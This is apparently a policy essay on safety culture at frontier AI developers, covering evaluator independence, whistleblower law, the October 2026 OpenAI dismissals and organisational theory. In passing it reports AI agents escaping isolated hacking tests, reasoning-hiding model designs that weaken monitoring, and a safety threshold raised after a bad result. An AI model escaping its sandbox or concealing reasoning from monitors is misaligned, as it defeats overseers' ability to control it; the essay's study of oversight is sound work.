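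The investigation of the Hugging Face breach is the best evidence that this dependence affects what evaluators write. According to Reuters, METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the researchers had pointed out gaps in the data. METR and Redwood stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. They also acknowledged that their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report were influenced by the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents.

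They were honest to admit this, and their reasoning was not selfish, because a harsher report might have meant no outside investigation of the next breach. But their admission suggests that readers should treat published criticism from such evaluators as a minimum, since evaluators may well leave out some criticisms in order to be invited back by the developer.

Commercial evaluators have further interests. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, Accenture's AI business. Accenture also helps businesses deploy AI, and Accenture and Anthropic expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. Faculty's chief executive told Reuters that independence and transparency are critical, but any firm selling evaluations has a commercial reason to say this. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. thezvi reports that Goodfire turned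 the idea down, which is a sign of independence, but also that its work looks much like contract work for OpenAI.

Some firms also have an interest in arguing that the current evaluators aren't enough. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners that regulators place permanently in the largest banks, but Krell notes that those banks get whole teams. He may be right about the numbers, but six people can still be effective if they choose what to read and the staff can't predict their choice. METR seems to have more of that freedom at Anthropic than Apollo has at OpenAI.

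The field is also very small. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and people move between the evaluators and the developers. Brundage used to work at OpenAI, as did METR's founder, Beth Barnes. Former employees know where a company's problems are likely to be, but they may have friends there or hope to go back. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people moving in either direction, disclosure of financial ties, and standard terms to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. Long waiting periods would at first exclude many of the people who understand how frontier models work.

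One measure the companies and evaluators have discussed would bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would reduce the risk of leaks, but it would also mean that nobody could compare the companies from the inside. Someone with access to both OpenAI and Anthropic might have recognised their weak monitoring of hacking tests as a shared fault before either company had a breach.

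Several proposals would reduce developers' control over their evaluators. Tech Policy Press published a plan for frontier developers to pay into a common fund, on the grounds that philanthropy is too unpredictable and too small to support the field. No single company could then punish an evaluator by withholding payment. But the fund would be started by the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, whose report on outside assessments describes using them "where appropriate". Brundage and colleagues suggest an official body to oversee auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on how independent and how qualified outside evaluators should be.

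Whether the developer can end the arrangement matters more than any of this. The federal agency that examines America's national banks is funded largely by fees from those banks, but a bank can't stop paying because it dislikes a report, or make the examiners leave. An embedded evaluator whose access depends on a voluntary agreement lacks that protection.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board shows that a company can give outsiders some of this protection voluntarily. The board reviews Meta's decisions to remove or leave up posts on its platforms. In 2019 the company, then called Facebook, committed $130 million to an irrevocable trust to fund the board, so it couldn't take the money back after an unwelcome ruling. But Meta decides whether to add more when the money runs low, and in 2022 it added $150 million.

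Meta must carry out the Oversight Board's decisions about individual posts, such as an order to restore a photograph, unless doing so could break the law. The board can only recommend changes to Meta's policies, such as the rule under which Meta removed the photograph, but Meta must respond to those recommendations publicly.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have given its evaluators any binding power. A developer could follow Meta's example by putting several years of funding into a trust and letting the evaluators make one narrow kind of decision. For example, they could suspend a test after an agent escapes, until a board committee meets. Researchers would resent the interruptions, and evaluators might be too cautious because delays don't affect them. Limiting each suspension to a few days would keep the delays short.

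The Oversight Board had secure funding and could make binding decisions, but Facebook did not always give it the information it needed. Facebook's cross-check system gave prominent users' posts extra review before removal. When the company referred its suspension of Donald Trump to the board in 2021, it did not mention cross-check until the board asked whether his accounts had gone through the ordinary process. Facebook then said that it used the system for only a small number of decisions. Later that year, documents leaked by a former employee showed that cross-check covered millions of users.

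## Can staff raise safety concerns without losing their jobs?

The public learned how widely Facebook used its cross-check system from documents that a former employee leaked. Staff are often the only people who know about a fault before it does any harm, so their reports can alert a regulator to a systemic deficiency early. How a company treats staff who report faults is also evidence of its safety culture. Most of that culture is hard to see from outside, but a dismissal has a date and a stated reason, and the remaining staff will draw conclusions from it.

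*OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of a *New York Times* report about two OpenAI employees who emailed top executives months before the breach of Hugging Face. They worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures.

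The *Times* saw the messages, so they are better evidence of production pressure than anything in OpenAI's own accounts of the breach. The executives answered the employees' warning, so they had at least read it, although the newspaper wrote that they ignored the employees. They put the release date ahead of the concern, so the employees needed a way to reach somebody who could overrule them.

### Where a concern can stop

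Suppose an engineer at an AI developer notices that a supposedly isolated test network can reach the internet. She may decide this isn't worth mentioning if the connection has been open for months and nothing has happened. If she tells her line manager, he can close it, but he may leave it open because he has a launch date to meet or assumes that the security team already knows.

If he passes the concern on, it may go to a safety committee. Such committees mostly review assessments of particular models, so a fault in a test network could fall outside the agenda. Committee members may also depend on the executives they have to challenge. In 2025 an OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete, for its article *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, that the company had put all safety governance under its Safety Advisory Group, whose leaders serve one-year terms. Rotation brings in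 new opinions, but a leader who will need another job at the company next year has a reason to avoid making enemies.

The next option is the board, which meets occasionally and usually hears about problems from the executives responsible for them. Even going to the board directly may achieve little. In NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, five people said that OpenAI staff had taken security concerns to both top leaders and the board, and that some came away thinking management cared more about keeping up with competitors. Finally, the board or the engineer could tell a regulator, but the regulator may have no power to act if the open connection breaks no rule.

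Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of serious warnings get through each of these four handovers. Only 24% would then reach the regulator. If staff took three in ten of the stalled warnings straight to the regulator, the figure would rise to 47%. Some filtering is useful, because a board that heard every complaint would soon stop listening. But a direct route helps most where the same executives control several of the handovers, since one person's decision can then stop a warning at all of them.

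### What departing staff could say in 2024

In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems far more capable than people, announced within hours of each other that they were leaving. Leike then wrote publicly that safety culture had taken second place to "shiny products". In posts quoted by Instapundit's *SKYNET SMILES*, he added that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had promised this work a fifth of its computing power the year before, so someone could have measured how much the team received.

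OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign. OpenAI backed down after the press reported on the agreements. Kokotajlo later told Fortune (2024) that staff who tried to publish research about the risks of highly capable AI also faced a "chilling effect", and that the communications and lobbying departments had a growing say in what staff could publish.

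In June 2024 he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, whereas many of the risks that worried them came from legal conduct. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid staff to criticize them over risks, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body, and to support open criticism. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed.

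OpenAI released most former employees from their promises of silence and said it would not take back their shares. It also published a policy on raising concerns. These changes removed a financial threat to people who had left, but current employees could still lose their jobs for raising concerns. The reasons for a dismissal are also much harder to judge than the wording of a contract.

OpenAI dismissed a safety researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that it was unclear what he and a colleague had supposedly leaked. Aschenbrenner says the leak was a pretext and that OpenAI fired him for taking security concerns to the board. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company accused her of sexual discrimination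 against a male colleague, which she denies, and said her departure had nothing to do with her objections. Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case. The company would find it just as hard to convince its staff that it had not retaliated.

### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive information. They were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research during their investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

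The dismissals followed a leak investigation. On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its reasoning. According to The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI's security staff suspected the three researchers of passing secrets about model design to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood who had helped METR. The security staff asked to see the researchers' personal phones and found that some had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete automatically. OpenAI fired all three about a week later.

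Korbak and Balesni linked their dismissals to their contact with outside evaluators. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, only verbally and without details, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in the post, reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Balesni wrote that the company no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He says OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt.

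Wang says OpenAI told her the reason was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. By her account, she had needed the access for earlier work, had asked the company to remove it nearly a year before, and had immediately reported opening a sensitive message by mistake. An OpenAI spokeswoman then told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what she had done wrong.

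OpenAI denies that it fired anyone for raising concerns. It says the three safety researchers it fired each broke its rules more than once, and that their misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also says that Signal was not an approved app, but that using it was not the only reason for the firings. Its 9 October statement, reported in Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), cited a "breach of trust" but gave no specifics.

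Nobody has publicly proved that any of the three leaked a secret, or that OpenAI punished them for their views. All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies passing any to The Information. The deleted messages might have settled part of the dispute. OpenAI could reasonably see their deletion as an attempt to hide something, but Korbak calls it basic security practice in Silicon Valley.

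The timing also supports both sides. On 10 September Balesni posted that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans, and the next day Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad to be allowed to say so. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* quotes both posts. The company evidently tolerated harsh public criticism, at least for a few weeks. But it may have been less tolerant of staff talking privately to people able to investigate it. Korbak had argued internally that METR wasn't getting enough access.

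The effect on colleagues doesn't depend on who is right. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns. This is second-hand, and he has an interest in saying it. But the fear would be rational, because an engineer who can't tell which conversations led to Korbak losing his job has good reason to avoid any like them.

The three asked OpenAI to clarify how employees may work with outside safety organisations. A research leader at OpenAI replied in a memo that the company "strongly" agreed with their recommendations. As thezvi points out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI would have said so whether or not it meant it, so the rules it writes are a better test. The terms it agreed with Apollo in November are clear, but they are not very encouraging because they let assessors interview only approved staff.

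On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Representative Casar asked OpenAI what the three fired employees had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They wanted answers by 13 November, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). They also complained that OpenAI's reply to an earlier letter had left out the two employees' warnings about monitoring.

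### What the law protects

The EU's Code of Practice mentions not retaliating against staff only as an example, but California's SB 53, the EU's whistleblower directive and a bill before the US Congress would each protect staff who report some kinds of safety concerns. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, tried to fast-track it in late September and it was still pending in November.

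| | California SB 53 | EU whistleblower directive | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former workers, contractors, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through work | Current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies |
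| Which risks qualify | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; a breach of SB 53 | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act since August 2026 | Security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology; breaches of federal law; failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public |
| Whom they may tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and certain colleagues with power to investigate | The company or the authorities; the public in limited circumstances | Regulators, Congress, and managers or colleagues with power to investigate |
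| Remedies | Lawsuit, temporary court orders and legal fees | Compensation and interim relief under national law | Complaint to the Labor Department, then a lawsuit; reinstatement, back pay and damages |

SB 53 partly addresses the complaint that dangerous conduct may be legal. A large developer must follow its published safety framework, so an employee who reports a breach of the framework is reporting a breach of the law. An engineer who reports an open connection qualifies for protection if the framework requires hacking tests to run in isolation, but may not if it requires only that tests be "appropriately secured". A vague framework therefore gives staff less protection.

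She might also fall outside SB 53 because maintaining networks isn't obviously a job in managing catastrophic risk. California's general whistleblower law would protect her if she reported what she reasonably believed was illegal, but not if she was merely worried. The federal bill covers more people and comes closer to what the 2024 letter asked for, because employees could report a company's failure to respond to a danger even if no law was broken. The EU directive is broad too, but an engineer working in San Francisco for an American employer would probably struggle to use it.

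SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove. An employee has to show that a protected report contributed to the dismissal. The developer then has to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. If Korbak's internal warnings about monitoring met the law's definition of danger, and a court found that they had contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI could no longer defend the dismissal by alleging a breach of trust without explaining it.

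However, none of the three texts clearly protects his conversations with METR, a private evaluator rather than an authority or a manager. This is a serious omission because developers and governments increasingly rely on such evaluators. A legislature could fix it by adding auditors and embedded evaluators to the list of people whom staff may tell.

### How pilots report their own mistakes

Protection from retaliation helps people who report somebody else's fault more than it helps the engineer who left the connection open herself. Aviation handles cases like hers better. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other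 airlines.

The FAA set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the reports the following year. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System is confidential but not anonymous. Pilots give their names, and an analyst can phone them with questions. NASA then removes the identifying details, adds the report to a public database and alerts the FAA or an airport if the hazard is urgent.

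The FAA doesn't use these reports to punish the people who file them, unless they involve an accident or a crime. If it learns of a violation in another way, it will normally waive the penalty for a pilot who reported it within ten days, if the violation was unintentional and the pilot has had no other recent one. The pilot risks little by reporting, and other crews learn about the hazard.

An organization with a just culture doesn't punish staff for honest mistakes but does hold them accountable for recklessness. An engineer who forgets to close a connection has made an honest mistake. One who skips a safety check because the whole team skips it has picked up a bad habit, and the remedy is mostly to change the team's workload and rules. One who knows that an AI agent has escaped and switches off the monitor to finish on time is reckless. A common test is whether a colleague with the same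 training would have done the same thing in that position. If so, punishing the individual won't fix the cause.

People will trust such a system only if they know beforehand which conduct will be punished and believe that someone fair will judge it. OpenAI's handling of its dismissals was weak in this respect, even if its reasons were good. A just culture would not protect an employee who knowingly leaked a model's design, but staff can't distinguish that offence from ordinary contact with an auditor if the company calls both a breach of trust.

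An AI version would need a host that neither sells models nor punishes developers. It could have told Anthropic in June 2026 that another company's agents were escaping from hacking tests. But removing names works for pilots because there are hundreds of thousands of them. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a description of the test might identify the company, the team and even the engineer. The host would probably have to send warnings privately to other developers and publish less detailed versions after a delay.

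### What developers may reasonably keep secret

Developers have good reasons to restrict what staff tell outsiders. A stolen model or training method could help a hostile state as well as a competitor, so leaks are also a safety problem. On 13 October the US Justice Department said agents had arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to NDTV, he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for an AI venture. These are allegations, but a company facing such threats must be able to investigate leaks and dismiss the people who cause them.

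This justifies controlling who receives a secret, but not forbidding staff to tell any outsider about a danger. American law already protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected breach of the law. The EU directive similarly treats public disclosure mostly as a last resort, for when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent.

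Sometimes, though, staff can't fully explain a safety concern without revealing confidential information. The dismissed researchers feared that new model designs would hide the written reasoning that lets people monitor AI agents. An engineer would have to describe the design to explain that danger properly, and Anthropic withholds model designs even from METR. Government officials with secure facilities and enough expertise could hear such a concern without exposing the design to competitors. For this to work, the law must protect the engineer even when the design breaks no rule. The federal bill would do so if the danger were specific enough.

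## Which parts of safety culture cannot be written into a rule?

A law that protects an engineer who reports a danger can't make her manager welcome the report. Much of safety culture consists of reactions like the manager's, so legislators have to work out how far a rule can influence them.

### Three levels of culture

The organisational psychologist Edgar Schein divided culture into three levels, which the IAEA's *Safety culture in nuclear installations* (2002) applies to nuclear plants. Artefacts are what a visitor can see and hear, such as office layout and how people behave. Espoused values are what the organisation says it believes in. Basic assumptions are beliefs that its members take so much for granted that they rarely discuss them.

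A plant may declare that safety is a priority while its staff take risks to meet production targets. Schein treats such a mismatch as a sign that an unstated assumption is guiding what people do. *National and Occupational Culture Factors in Safety Culture* (Schein, 2014) gives the example of American companies that praise teamwork but reward individuals, because they assume that only an individual can be held responsible for a result.

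At an AI developer, the artefact might be a command that stops a training run, and the espoused value might be a line in the staff handbook saying that anyone may use it. The assumption might be that an engineer who stops a run unnecessarily will never lead another project. A law can require both the command and the handbook line, and an inspector can check that the command works. But requiring the line doesn't make staff believe it, and a law can't forbid the assumption, which engineers may have learned from seeing what happened to one colleague.

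Outsiders have trouble even finding such assumptions. Schein thinks surveys miss most of them and prefers group interviews. A consultant he knew would ask workers which rules mattered in their job, whether it was ever all right to break one, and why. One group in New York explained that they took off their safety glasses in manholes on hot days because the lenses steamed up. When someone sincerely asked doctors why they didn't wash their hands more often, they complained that it took too much time, and hospitals installed dispensers that were easier to reach.

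Once the reason for a habit is known, a rule can sometimes deal with it, for instance by requiring glasses that don't steam up. But these people were explaining their habits to someone who couldn't fine their employer. Even the nuclear industry had made little progress with assumptions by 2002, when *A framework for the organizational assumptions underlying safety culture* (Packer, 2002) found that the industry's literature covered artefacts and stated values at length but that assumptions were poorly understood.

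### A duty to have a good culture

A legislature could ignore these levels and require a good safety culture, as Norway does for its oil industry, but the term has no agreed meaning. Hopkins (2018), in *The Use and Abuse of “Culture”*, would like to banish it from the English language. Very few organisations have a safety culture under the original definition, which makes safety an overriding priority, but in everyday use every organisation has one, even if it is bad. Schein adds that executives, engineers and operators within one company tend to make different assumptions about safety, so there may be no single culture for a court to assess.

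*Regulating the Intangible*, a paper on regulation and safety culture, argues that regulators enforce standards but also influence an industry by setting its agenda and introducing new concepts. A vague duty can still help them do the latter, provided that the penalties are for breaking more definite rules.

If the penalties depend on the vague duty itself, companies get to decide what compliance looks like. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how this happened under the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination without clearly defining it. According to Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, which summarises her work, employers had to work out what discrimination meant and measure their own compliance. They adopted grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies. In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues found that these became symbols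 of compliance and later influenced what judges thought the law required.

*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) analysed a representative sample of federal court opinions from the 35 years after the Act. Employers did much better when judges treated such procedures as evidence of fairness without examining whether they worked. Some of those judges may already have favoured the employer and cited its procedures to support their decision, so the procedures may not explain the whole difference.

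The EU's Code of Practice encourages similar deference, because the presumption of compliance in Measure 8.1 gives officials less reason to ask whether the risk officer's objections ever change a decision.

### Symbolic compliance in good faith

A company can comply only symbolically and still be acting in good faith. In the 1977 sociology paper *Formal Structure as Myth and Ceremony*, Meyer and Rowan argue that when an organisation's results are hard to judge, its survival depends on having the departments and procedures that outsiders expect. It is much harder to inspect what a school has taught someone than to inspect a car, for example. Schools therefore follow accepted rules about teachers' credentials and topics of study, and keep their support whether or not the pupils learn much. Close inspection would reveal the gap between the official structure and the daily work, so people inside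 and outside the organisation avoid it, largely in good faith. Meyer and Rowan call this separation "decoupling".

Organisations value some units, including safety departments, whether or not those units contribute measurably to output. Nobody can yet test a frontier AI model's safety reliably, so in this respect a model is more like an education than a car. A developer can therefore earn credit for a large safety team even if the team has no influence.

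A structure that a company adopts for show may still do some good. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law*, an article about Edelman's later book, discusses when symbolic structures might be effective. One condition, judging by California's workplace inspections, is that someone checks more than the paperwork. Even a risk officer appointed to please regulators gains a right to see documents, and may start to use it. A rule should therefore cover what the officer does, as well as whether the company has one.

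### Drifting while following the rules

Barkett and colleagues argue that even an organisation that honestly completes every safety process can have a disaster, because normalisation of deviance works through rule-following. In each of their historical cases, people raised concerns through the proper channels, and managers followed procedure when overruling them.

Kroll and colleagues describe how risk staff at Silicon Valley Bank ran a stress test, which showed that a rise in interest rates would reduce the value of the bank's bonds. They responded by changing important assumptions in the model. About two and a half years later, rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and the bank collapsed. The bank would have complied with a rule that required only a stress test.

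Rules can also make people less likely to notice problems the rules don't cover. *Taming Prometheus*, a review of research on safety culture (Silbey, 2009), describes an oil leak in the Guadalupe Dunes in California that lasted 38 years. The responsible agencies were used to sudden spills, so a slow leak didn't fit any category they recognised. American laws that require AI developers to report only catastrophic events could similarly lead people to overlook smaller incidents.

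Barkett and colleagues would require companies to record safety objections, answer them in writing and escalate them through a channel that bypasses managers under pressure to release. Before each release, staff would also have to write down a plausible chain of decisions that could end in failure. These rules would leave a dated record of any drift in a company's standards, though they wouldn't prevent it.

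Silicon Valley Bank's history suggests that developers should also have to report any change they make to a safety test after a bad result. Suppose a developer's policy is to withhold any model that completes more than 20% of a set of dangerous tasks. A model completes 25%, and the developer raises the limit to 30%. The developer may have a good reason, but someone outside the company should be able to read it.

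### What inspectors don't hear and can't judge

Inspection can make people less candid. Silbey reports that in the US military, fear of surveillance and of publicity about near misses led to secrecy, which led to more near misses. Engineers at an AI developer who expect an inspector to read their messages may start to discuss their worries by phone, and the inspector would then learn less despite having more access.

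The usual remedy is to have one body collect reports and another punish violations, as American aviation does. A regulator should also treat silence as a finding, so if a developer's reporting channel receives nothing for six months, an inspector should ask why. *Culture follows structure*, from HSSIB, England's health safety investigator, argues that staff silence reflects the system people work in rather than their character.

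Inspectors also know less than the people they inspect, and Barkett and colleagues argue that the gap grows every year. But many questions about management need little technical expertise. An inspector who isn't an expert can check whether an executive answered an objection or how long a run was stopped, but judging whether the answer was right takes an expert.

An assurance case can help with that. In this document, which Kroll and colleagues discuss, a company makes specific claims about a system's safety and gives evidence for each. It can also specify who must make the claims, who must challenge them and who decides between the two sides. An official who couldn't have written the argument may still notice that evidence is missing. But a company with better experts can also make a bad argument more persuasive, so the official will sometimes need independent experts to read it.

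### Who gets the blame

Silbey's deeper objection is that talk of safety culture hides who has power. The term is supposed to cover everyone in an organisation, but she argues that people often measure it by the attitudes of workers at the bottom, who have the least control over money and deadlines. The idea of one shared culture also obscures how executives and workers may want different things. And it makes dangerous technologies seem manageable when it might be better to do without some of them.

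After the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, a spokesman for the American chemical industry pointed to differences in "safety culture" between the United States and other countries. Eight months later the company had a similar accident at a sister plant in West Virginia, where inspectors found hundreds of longstanding violations. BP likewise named workers' fatigue as a root cause of the Texas City explosion, though workers were also tired at sites that had no major accident. The Baker Panel traced the fatigue to managers who relied on routine overtime instead of hiring more people.

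Another of Silbey's examples is less convincing. She criticises a British judge for concentrating on labourers after a rail accident, but he called for better recruitment and training and an end to excessive overtime, which are all decisions for managers.

Her argument matters most for choosing a remedy. If an inquiry had blamed the Hugging Face breach on OpenAI's "culture", the company could have responded with a training course for the on-call staff who let the test continue on 27 June. The course would have done nothing about the executives who put the release date ahead of two employees' warnings about monitoring.

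Drawing on Silbey, Kroll and colleagues warn against treating culture as a component that a company can install. A good culture may allow a junior engineer to overrule a senior one, but the decision will stand only if the organisation has already agreed to accept a short-term loss to avoid a larger one. They are also wary of appointing official critics, because experiments have found that a devil's advocate has little effect when everyone knows the dissent is a formality.

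### Changing the structure instead

Hopkins agrees that blaming workers' attitudes is unfair and unhelpful, but he is more hopeful about changing a culture. He defines culture as a group's collective practices, or "the way we do things around here". The IAEA guide describes that phrase as too shallow because it leaves out the assumptions beneath the practices. But Hopkins's definition suits a regulator better, because managers can change practices directly, and beliefs may follow. For example, few people wore seat belts until the law required it, and now most think they are a good idea.

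On this view, culture comes largely from how an organisation is set up. The railways around Sydney had such a strong culture of punctuality that drivers sometimes sped to keep to the timetable, which contributed to a fatal accident in 1999. Managers had built that culture. They received punctuality figures after each rush hour, drivers faced sanctions for running late, and many staff worked only on keeping trains on time. Hopkins says in *Organising for Safety* that campaigns to win employees' "hearts and minds" seldom work.

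After its well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, BP put a safety manager on the management committee of each regional business. These managers reported to a more senior safety manager rather than to the head of the business, so they could oppose the head without risking their careers. Hopkins says BP then paid more attention to running its operations well, but he gives no accident figures, and the safety manager he quotes had reason to favor the arrangement.

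His other success story would be risky to copy at an AI developer. Shell insisted that a Korean shipyard dismiss managers when workers died, and safety improved dramatically. A shipyard manager can't easily hide a death, but a manager at an AI developer could hide an agent's escape, and the threat of dismissal would be a strong reason to do so.

Hopkins traces leaders' priorities in turn to outside pressure, such as public anger, financial loss and the threat of prosecution. He doubts that better character explains why today's chief executives care more about safety than their predecessors did. If he is right, regulators should spend less effort on what managers believe and more on whom they report to, what they earn bonuses for and what happens to them after a failure.

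Meyer and Rowan would reply that reporting lines can be ceremonial too. On the Sydney railways, punctuality was backed by figures, staff and penalties, which suggests a way to tell ceremonial reporting lines from real ones. An inspector could ask how often a developer's executives see figures on launch dates and how often on unanswered safety alerts, and which of the two affects anyone's bonus.

### When AI agents do the work

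Structures matter even more as AI agents take over work that people used to do. A cautious culture depends on people who hesitate, complain or mention something odd over lunch. According to *Building a Culture of Safety for AI*, people pay more attention to risks they face regularly or that could affect them personally, whereas the risks of AI are mostly rare, in the future or borne by others. An agent faces no personal risk, and its developer can't count on it to hesitate.

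Anthropic counted about 481 million transcripts in its search after the break-ins. A person spending one minute on each would need about 8 million hours, or more than 4,000 working years. The count measures how much the models do, not what share of the research they have taken over.

A developer that replaces people with agents could become less likely to hear about a problem. Suppose 20 people work on an experiment, and each has a 10% chance of noticing that the test network is open and saying so. If they act independently, there is an 88% chance that at least one of them speaks up. If agents take over most of the work and only two people remain, the chance falls to 19%. Adding more agents may not make up the difference, because copies of the same model will tend to miss the same things.

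In one respect, AI agents are easier to regulate than staff. A law can require a developer to limit what an agent connects to, record what it does and run a monitor that can halt it, but it can't control what an engineer takes for granted. Safety culture would still matter, but it would depend on the few people who set the agents' tasks and read the alerts. If one manager in a hurry launches 200 agents, there may be no engineer to slow them down.

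### Testing a claim of commitment

A law that said only "management must be committed to safety" would face most of these difficulties. The table divides that commitment into parts a law can require, parts an outsider can only monitor, and parts a regulator can only encourage.

| Sign of commitment | What a regulator can do | Evidence | Likely evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named executive is responsible for safety | Require it | Signed statement of duties, reporting line and budget | The executive has the title but reports to the head of research |
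| Named staff have authority to stop a run | Require it | Written authority, and a drill in which one of them stops a real run | Managers restart the run within an hour |
| Managers answer safety objections in writing | Require it | Dated objections and replies, with the name of the person who decided | Managers deal with objections by phone, or send everyone the same reply |
| The company reports changes to a safety test after a bad result | Require it | Old and new versions of the test, with reasons | The company changes the test just before the result |
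| Staff use their authority to stop runs | Monitor it | Logs of runs that met the company's own criteria for stopping; later careers of those who stopped them | Staff stop cheap runs and leave expensive ones alone |
| Objections change decisions | Monitor it | A sample of objections, traced to what the company then did | Managers accept cheap objections and reject costly ones |
| Executives want to hear bad news | Encourage it | Private group interviews; what happened to the last person who brought some | Executives give speeches about openness, and managers coach staff before interviews |
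| Staff assume that stopping a run by mistake won't harm their careers | Encourage it | Staff's explanations of when and why they break rules | Staff say what they think the company wants to hear |

The authority to stop a training run is worth little if the head of research can restart it straight away. Barkett and colleagues want safety staff to have a power to halt deployment that managers under pressure to ship can't override. A law could apply the same principle to training by letting only a board committee restart a stopped run. That would be slow unless the committee could meet at short notice.

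The law shouldn't require staff to stop a certain number of runs, because a quota would lead to pointless stops. The number of stops also doesn't mean much by itself, since a year without any could mean that nothing went wrong or that staff were afraid to stop a run. Suppose a monitor reads the logs of 500 runs and finds 12 that met the company's own criteria for stopping. If staff stopped three of them, they used their authority in a quarter of the runs that met the criteria. The monitor can ask managers about the other nine, and they may be able to explain some of them. A company might respond by narrowing its criteria, so the monitor should read those too.

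Executives' attitude to bad news is the hardest part of safety culture to regulate. Kroll and colleagues note that Meta's chief operating officer named her conference room "Only Good News". A regulator could order a company to rename such a room, but that would not make its staff more likely to report bad news. The regulator can protect those who do, and it can publicise cases in which a manager delayed a launch because of a junior colleague's warning, including some where the warning turned out to be wrong.
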